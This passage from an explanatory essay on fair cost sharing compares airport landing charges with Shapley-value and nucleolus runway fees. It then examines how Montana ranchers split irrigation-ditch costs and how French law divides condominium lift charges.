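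The airport also charges for noise, applying the runway charge a second time if a plane exceeds 83 decibels at the monitors when it takes off at night. During the day the limit is 90 decibels, and the surcharge is £500 plus £150 for each full decibel above that limit. Empty positioning flights get 75 per cent off the standard runway charge. The airport reviews its charges every year to reflect "changing market conditions" and may offer discounts to airlines that develop new services.

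Other airports combine weight with different factors. Belfast City Airport's *Schedule of Charges* (2026) sets a landing fee of £38.29 per tonne for aircraft of 2 tonnes or more and adds £9.58 per tonne for departures at busy times, such as weekday mornings from 6.30 to 9.00. In California, Santa Barbara Airport's *Airport Rates & Charges Overview* (2026) lists $3.70 per 1,000 pounds of weight for "signatory" airlines, which have an agreement with the airport, and $4.62 for others. Bristol Airport penalises breaches of its noise limits and charges for parking after the first 90 minutes.

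At most of these airports, the rate per tonne is the same for all but the lightest aircraft. Windsor International Airport in Canada is an exception. Its *Landing Fees* set domestic rates of $9.40 per tonne for planes of up to 21 tonnes, $12 for those of up to 45 tonnes, and $14 for anything heavier.

The table compares these tariffs with the fees calculated for 1968–69, giving each plane's charge as a multiple of the Friendship's. The weights used are about 20 tonnes for the Friendship, 30 for the Viscount and 150 for the 707.

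| Basis of the charge | Friendship | Viscount | Boeing 707 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value, 1968–69 | 1 | 1.2 | 33.4 |
| Nucleolus, 1968–69 | 1 | 1 | 13.1 |
| Same rate for every tonne, as at Birmingham now | 1 | 1.5 | 7.5 |
| Rates that rise with weight, as at Windsor | 1 | 1.9 | 11.2 |

Among these three planes, the heavier ones need more runway, but a charge based on weight does not depend on how many others need the same stretch. At a flat rate by weight, the 707 would therefore have paid much less, relative to the Friendship, than under either of the game-theoretic rules.

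A flat rate per tonne would even have broken the no-subsidy condition. To avoid a subsidy, 707s had to pay at least £101.64 per movement to cover the last segment, which only they needed. At the same rate per tonne, a Viscount would have paid a fifth of that, about £20, and the 9,555 Viscount movements alone would have raised some £194,000, far more than the runway's entire cost of £117,676. A flat rate that raised only the cost of the runway had to be much lower, so the other aircraft would have paid for part of the last segment.

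Whether the present tariff at Birmingham has the same effect depends on the current mix of aircraft and the cost of each part of the runway, neither of which appears in a price list. Modern tariffs also have to recover the costs of terminals, security and navigation, so the landing charge alone isn't enough to determine whether one group of airlines subsidises another across the whole airport.

Birmingham, Belfast City, Santa Barbara and Windsor all charge by weight, not by runway segment. The studies of Birmingham, Labacolla and the airport with code-sharing calculate fees that an airport could charge, but they don't document an airport that uses the Shapley rule today. Such an airport would be better evidence that the rule is accepted in practice than another set of calculated fees, especially if its airlines had agreed to the rule after seeing the alternatives.

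One reason an airport might not bother to correct this is that the amounts can be small. At Birmingham, the runway beyond what a Comet needed cost £12,827. Even if the operators of larger planes had paid none of that, covering it would have added less than £1 to the charge for each of the other 13,287 movements. To correct this, the airport would have needed a separate cost estimate and traffic forecast for every segment, whereas a charge by weight requires only a figure from the aircraft's certificate.

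## Irrigation ditches and apartment lifts

Airports mostly charge by weight, so evidence of how people share a runway-like cost in practice has to come from elsewhere. Irrigation ditches and lifts have the same cost structure as a runway. A ditch carries water from a river across one ranch after another. Each rancher needs it only as far as their own ranch, so a ditch that reaches the last ranch also serves everyone upstream. Similarly, a second-floor flat needs a lift that goes up two floors, and a lift to the fifth floor serves it at no extra cost.

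The segments of a ditch are the stretches between one ranch's turn-off and the next. The shared costs are mostly for repairing the headgate, clearing silt and rebuilding the banks. For a lift, the first segment includes everything that even the shortest lift needs, and each later segment is one more storey.

### How Montana ranchers share the cost

Aadland and Kolpin studied irrigation ditches in Carbon and Stillwater counties in Montana. According to Thomson, their 1998 paper described segment splitting as standard for such ditches. Judging by the counts in their later study, a 2001 working paper published in 2004, it isn't even the most common method.

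Most of these ditches have only an unwritten agreement, so Aadland and Kolpin mailed two surveys to everyone in the two counties who held a water right. They received 270 usable replies about 98 ditches. Four of these had a single user, which left 94 of the 155 ditches in the area with several users. On 67 ditches, which Aadland and Kolpin call the average class, everyone paid the same rate towards every repair, wherever it was. The other 27 belonged to the serial class, in which nobody pays for repairs downstream of their own land.

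Neighbours gave conflicting answers on 18 ditches, and the researchers usually went with the majority. Some ranchers near the headgate may not hear about repairs at the far end, so the two kinds of rule would look the same to them.

Besides ditches that split costs by segment, the serial class includes ditches where each rancher maintains only the stretch on their own property. *Equity Basis Selection in Allocation Environments* (Aadland and Kolpin, 2011), a follow-up on the same ditches, excluded 14 of the 98 because they had a single user or worked this way. If four of the 14 had a single user, the other ten were own-stretch ditches. Removing those ten from the serial class leaves about 17 of 94 ditches, fewer than one in five, that split costs by segment.

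Even on those 17, ranchers didn't necessarily split the cost equally. In both classes of ditch, the rate was per user, per irrigated acre or per water share, which is part ownership of the ditch and a claim to part of its water. Of the 84 ditches in the follow-up, 53 had a rate per water share, 19 per user and 12 per acre.

One rancher described a ditch with four owners and five shares, two of which belonged to the last owner because of the size of his land. The owners split the cost of work at the head of the ditch among all five shares, the cost of work beyond the first owner's headgate among the other four, and so on. The table shows the results of this and other methods for four ranchers whose ditch segments cost 8, 3, 2 and 5, the same as the runway segments. Rancher D holds two of the five shares, and each segment lies on the land of the rancher at its end.

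| Method | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average, per user | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Average, per share | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 7.2 |
| By segment, per user (Shapley value) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 9 |
| By segment, per share | 1.6 | 2.35 | 3.02 | 11.03 |
| Own stretch only | 8 | 3 | 2 | 5 |

A would pay four times as much for its own stretch as under the Shapley value, yet both methods count as serial. The 27 serial ditches are therefore evidence that some ranchers want protection from downstream costs, but not that they favour an equal split of each segment. An average rule doesn't always break the no-subsidy condition. Charging per user breaks it here, as it did for the four planes, but charging per share does not, because A, B and C together pay 10.8 for a ditch that would cost them 13.

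The rancher also gave a practical reason for splitting costs by segment. Upstream owners have no say in what happens below their headgates, so the last owner can clean or repair the long final stretch without getting everyone to agree to pay.

### Which ditches use which rule

Aadland and Kolpin used a probit model, a standard statistical method for explaining a choice between two options, to predict each ditch's rule from local conditions. The table gives the main effects for an otherwise typical ditch.

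| Difference between ditches | Change in the probability of an average rule, in percentage points | Suggested explanation |
|---|---|---|
| One more user | +0.9 | Higher costs call for more cooperation, and a single rate is easier to calculate |
| Two miles from the river to the first user instead of one | +20.6 | Everyone needs this stretch |
| One more mile added at the tail since the ditch was first built | −4.0 | The original users want protection from the cost of serving newcomers |
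| Originally irrigated land centred a tenth further down the ditch | +4.4 | Users near the tail vote for lower bills |

Average rules were also more likely where the soil absorbed water poorly or where more users had land near a town. Serial rules were more likely where more rain fell in the growing season, perhaps because ranchers who depended less on the ditch had less need to cooperate.

The large effect of the first stretch makes sense because the rules differ less, proportionally, when that stretch is expensive. If the first segment in the example cost 80 instead of 8, the Shapley shares would be 20, 21, 22 and 27, and equal division would charge everyone 22.5. Nobody would then pay much more under the simpler rule.

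The effect of the land's location is harder to reconcile with fairness. Aadland and Kolpin considered two possibilities for ditches with most of their land near the tail. A sense of fairness might lead the ranchers to protect upstream users with a serial rule, or the users near the tail might vote for an average rule to reduce their own bills. The data fit the second possibility better.

The model classified 87 of the 94 ditches correctly, but guessing "average" every time would have been right for 67. It was tested on the same ditches it was fitted to, so it might do worse elsewhere. An average rule may also cause, rather than result from, two of the conditions that the model uses to predict it. Joining at the tail costs less under an average rule than under segment splitting, so over a century the rule could attract more users and move the irrigated land downstream.

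### Ranchers with unequal land

Suppose two ranchers take water at the same point on the ditch. One irrigates 200 acres of hay, and the other irrigates half an acre of lawn. They need the same length of ditch, so the symmetry axiom requires them to pay the same if each rancher counts as one user. The owner of the lawn could reasonably object that only the hay provides a livelihood.

Charging by the acre answers this objection but creates another. An acre in a large field is usually worth more to a farmer than an acre in a small one, because fences take up less of the land and moving machinery takes less time. Some crops can also earn more per acre than others. A rancher growing a less profitable crop may therefore reject equal charges per acre for the same reason the owner of the lawn rejects equal charges per user.

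According to Aadland and Kolpin's benefit inequity principle, users are less likely to share costs per user or per acre the more unequally the ditch benefits those units. On otherwise typical ditches, raising the standard deviation of users' irrigated land by 50 acres made charging per user about 20 percentage points less likely. They also cite Dayton-Johnson's study of much larger irrigation systems in Mexico, where economic inequality made users less likely to share both water and costs equally.

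The evidence for this principle is suggestive but limited. The model identified only 10 of the 19 ditches that charged per user. It accounted for the size of holdings and non-crop uses of water, but not for differences in profit between crops, so the objection about crops remains largely untested.

Most of these ditches charge per water share, and each additional share brings a claim to more water. A rancher with two shares who pays twice as much for the same stretch may therefore be paying for twice the capacity, so the charges don't necessarily give different weights to users with the same need. Two ranchers with one share each still pay the same.

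### What French law requires for lifts

In France, the owners of flats in the same building share its running costs under a law of 1965. Article 10 makes them pay for shared services and equipment according to their *utilité objective*, or objective usefulness, to each property. For lifts, the charge varies with the floor and the area of the property, according to the government guide *Condominium expenses* (Service-Public, last checked in February 2026).

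"Objective" means that the charge depends on whether an owner can use the lift, not on whether they do. In their legal commentary *Charges communes*, Vigneron and Thioye (2025) explain that an owner who always takes the stairs must still pay. The rule is close to the dummy axiom in that the owner of a ground-floor flat normally pays nothing, though that owner has to contribute if the lift also goes down to their cellar or parking space.

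French courts also reject equal division between floors. Service-Public's *Do you have to pay the same elevator charges …?* describes an owner's challenge to a building's rule that owners of flats on different floors should pay equal lift charges. The appeal court upheld the rule, but in May 2019 the Court of Cassation, France's highest civil court, overturned that decision because the charges had to take account of each flat's floor. Vigneron and Thioye cite earlier cases in which courts struck out lift charges based on the number of owners or on each owner's general share of the building.

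These rulings don't support the Shapley value, because they divide charges by usefulness rather than cost. Suppose a maintenance contract costs €900 a year however many floors the lift serves. All three flats above the ground floor have the same stand-alone cost, so the Shapley value would charge them €300 each. A French court would strike out that division because the lift is more useful to the third floor than to the first. The law also allows a larger flat to be charged more than a smaller one on the same floor, even if both cause the same cost.

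A different provision, Article 30, covers the cost of installing a lift. It requires the owners' assembly to divide the cost of improvements "in proportion to the advantages" that each owner will receive. Courts measure the advantage by the increase in the flat's value, according to *A Law-and-Economics Perspective on Cost-Sharing Rules for a Condo Elevator* (Crettez and Deloche, 2019).

### Which ways of paying for a lift are stable?

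Crettez and Deloche assume that a lift has a fixed cost $c_f$ plus the same cost $c_s$ for every storey. If there is one owner per floor and $h(S)$ is the highest floor on which a member of coalition $S$ lives, the coalition's own lift would cost

$$c(S)=c_f+c_s\,h(S).$$

They call a division stable if it meets the no-subsidy condition, and they prove that it does whenever the owners' shares never fall from one floor to the next. The reason is simple. With $n$ floors, the owners on the lowest $k$ floors then pay at most a fraction $k/n$ of the total, so together they pay no more than

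$$\frac{k}{n}\,(c_f+n\,c_s)=\frac{k}{n}\,c_f+k\,c_s\;\le\;c_f+k\,c_s ,$$

which is what a lift to floor $k$ would cost. As with the runway, checking the lowest floors is enough.

Equal division therefore passes this test for a lift, where every extra storey costs the same. It fails for the four planes, because the last segment of their runway costs 5, more than either of the two segments before it. Even for a lift, the test does not narrow the choice to one rule, because equal division, the Shapley value and charging everything to the top floor all pass.

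The test becomes stricter once it includes what each owner gains from the lift. Crettez and Deloche show that both equal division and the rule used in practice in France can then be unstable. Suppose a lift to the first floor would cost €50,000, one to the second €70,000, and one to the third €90,000. A lift would raise the value of the first-floor flat by €20,000, the unusually large second-floor flat by €100,000, and the third-floor flat by €30,000. The table gives payments in thousands of euros.

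| Division | First floor | Second floor | Third floor | Who would do better without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 30 | 30 | 30 | First floor, which gains only 20 |
| In proportion to gains | 12 | 60 | 18 | First and second floors, which pay 72 when their own lift would cost 70 |
| Shapley value, costs only | 16.67 | 26.67 | 46.67 | Third floor, which gains only 30 |
| Shapley value, gains included | 10 | 55 | 25 | Nobody |
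| Each floor keeps the profit it adds, from the bottom up | 20 | 50 | 20 | Nobody |

Crettez and Deloche use the last method to prove that a stable division always exists, with the same kind of airport profit game as Brânzei and colleagues. A lift to the first floor alone would lose money, so it adds no profit. Extending it to the second floor makes a profit of 50 possible, and the third floor adds another 10.

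In this example, dividing the cost by advantage fails because a flat on a lower floor gains more than the one above it. If each flat gained at least as much as the one below it, it would also pay at least as much, and the division would be stable. The legal rule is therefore most likely to fail in buildings where flats differ greatly in size or quality.

### A majority vote

Owners also have to vote to approve a lift and the division of its cost. In *Cost sharing in a Condo under Law's Umbrella*, Crettez and Deloche (2021) analysed this vote for a three-storey building. A group without enough votes can't install a lift, however much it would gain, so the voting rule changes what each coalition can achieve. Crettez and Deloche found that the owners would almost never approve the Shapley value.

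This is a serious practical problem for using the Shapley value in such a building, but a weak argument that the value is unfair. Suppose each owner in the example had one vote and the proposal was to pay 10, 55 and 25. The owners on the first and third floors could vote to pay 5 and 20 and charge the second floor 65. The same tactic works against any division that leaves room to charge the outvoted owner more. So a majority can have a good reason to reject a division even if all its members consider it fair.

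### Why the law may lead to disputes

In their 2021 paper, Crettez and Deloche point out that French law provides no precise method for dividing the cost of a lift. They argue that the law increases the risk of disputes between neighbours by tying payments to each owner's relative advantage. An owner can check the cost of an extra storey against an estimate, but a lift's effect on the value of a flat is a matter of opinion, and every owner has reason to understate it.

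Running costs raise a similar problem. Vigneron and Thioye note that every accepted method charges more for higher floors, but specialists disagree on how much more. The French consumer institute INC calls the usefulness criterion a major source of litigation, and the co-owners' association ARC (2025) reports that owners quite often complain that a neighbour or a ground-floor shop pays too little. In a Marseille case reproduced in CLCV's *Repartition des charges et abus de majorite*, two owners went to court in 2006 after the assembly rejected their proposals. Among other things, they wanted lift charges to be based on usefulness instead of the number of properties each person owned.

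These sources show that disputes happen, but not that they are more common under this law than under another. A comparison with other countries in Crettez and Deloche's overview would be more informative. Dutch owners, for example, pay equal parts unless their building's rules set a different split, while German owners normally pay according to their share of the property. Without figures on disputes in each country, the argument that French law causes more of them rests mainly on theory. A simpler rule might also lead to quarrels if people on the lower floors thought it unfair.

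### Does a rule last because it is fair?

Many of the Montana rules are decades old, and some have lasted more than a century. Aadland and Kolpin infer that the ranchers, as a group, consider them reasonably equitable. In their survey, 85 per cent of respondents chose fairness as an important reason for keeping their current method, more than chose any other reason.

However, ranchers have kept both average and serial rules for generations, and the survey result covers both. If long use proved a rule fair, then A should pay 4.5 on one ditch and 2 on another with the same costs. That might be right if the ditches differ in some morally relevant way, but some of the conditions that predict which rule a ditch uses, such as where most of the voters have their land, are unlikely to be morally relevant.

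Ranchers also have other reasons to leave a rule alone. One wrote, "If it ain't broke, don't fix it." A dispute can cost more than an imperfect division. Aadland and Kolpin give the example of a Montana ditch from the early 1890s whose owners spent four times as much on legal expenses as on maintaining and running it. An average rule is easy to calculate, especially with many users, and a rancher who loses a little under it may prefer the loss to an argument with the neighbours. The surveys also covered only ditches that still exist, so they can't show how often a rule caused a group to break up.

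French law can keep an unfair division of a building's charges in place. Owners normally need a unanimous vote to change how they share the charges, so anyone who pays too little can block a correction. An owner can ask a court at any time to strike out an illegal method, such as equal lift charges for different floors. But if the method is legal and only the figures are wrong, according to Service-Public, the owner must show an error of more than a quarter and usually has to sue within five years of the publication of the building's rules. An owner who pays 20 per cent too much may therefore go on doing so for decades, and the neighbours' acceptance of the charges would not show that they are fair.

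The opinions of people who lose under a rule would be better evidence. These are usually the ranchers near the headgate under an average rule, and those near the tail when costs are split by segment. If ranchers near the headgate called average rules unfair while those near the tail accepted segment splitting, that would support the Shapley value in a way the age of the rules cannot. The 85 per cent figure doesn't separate these groups.
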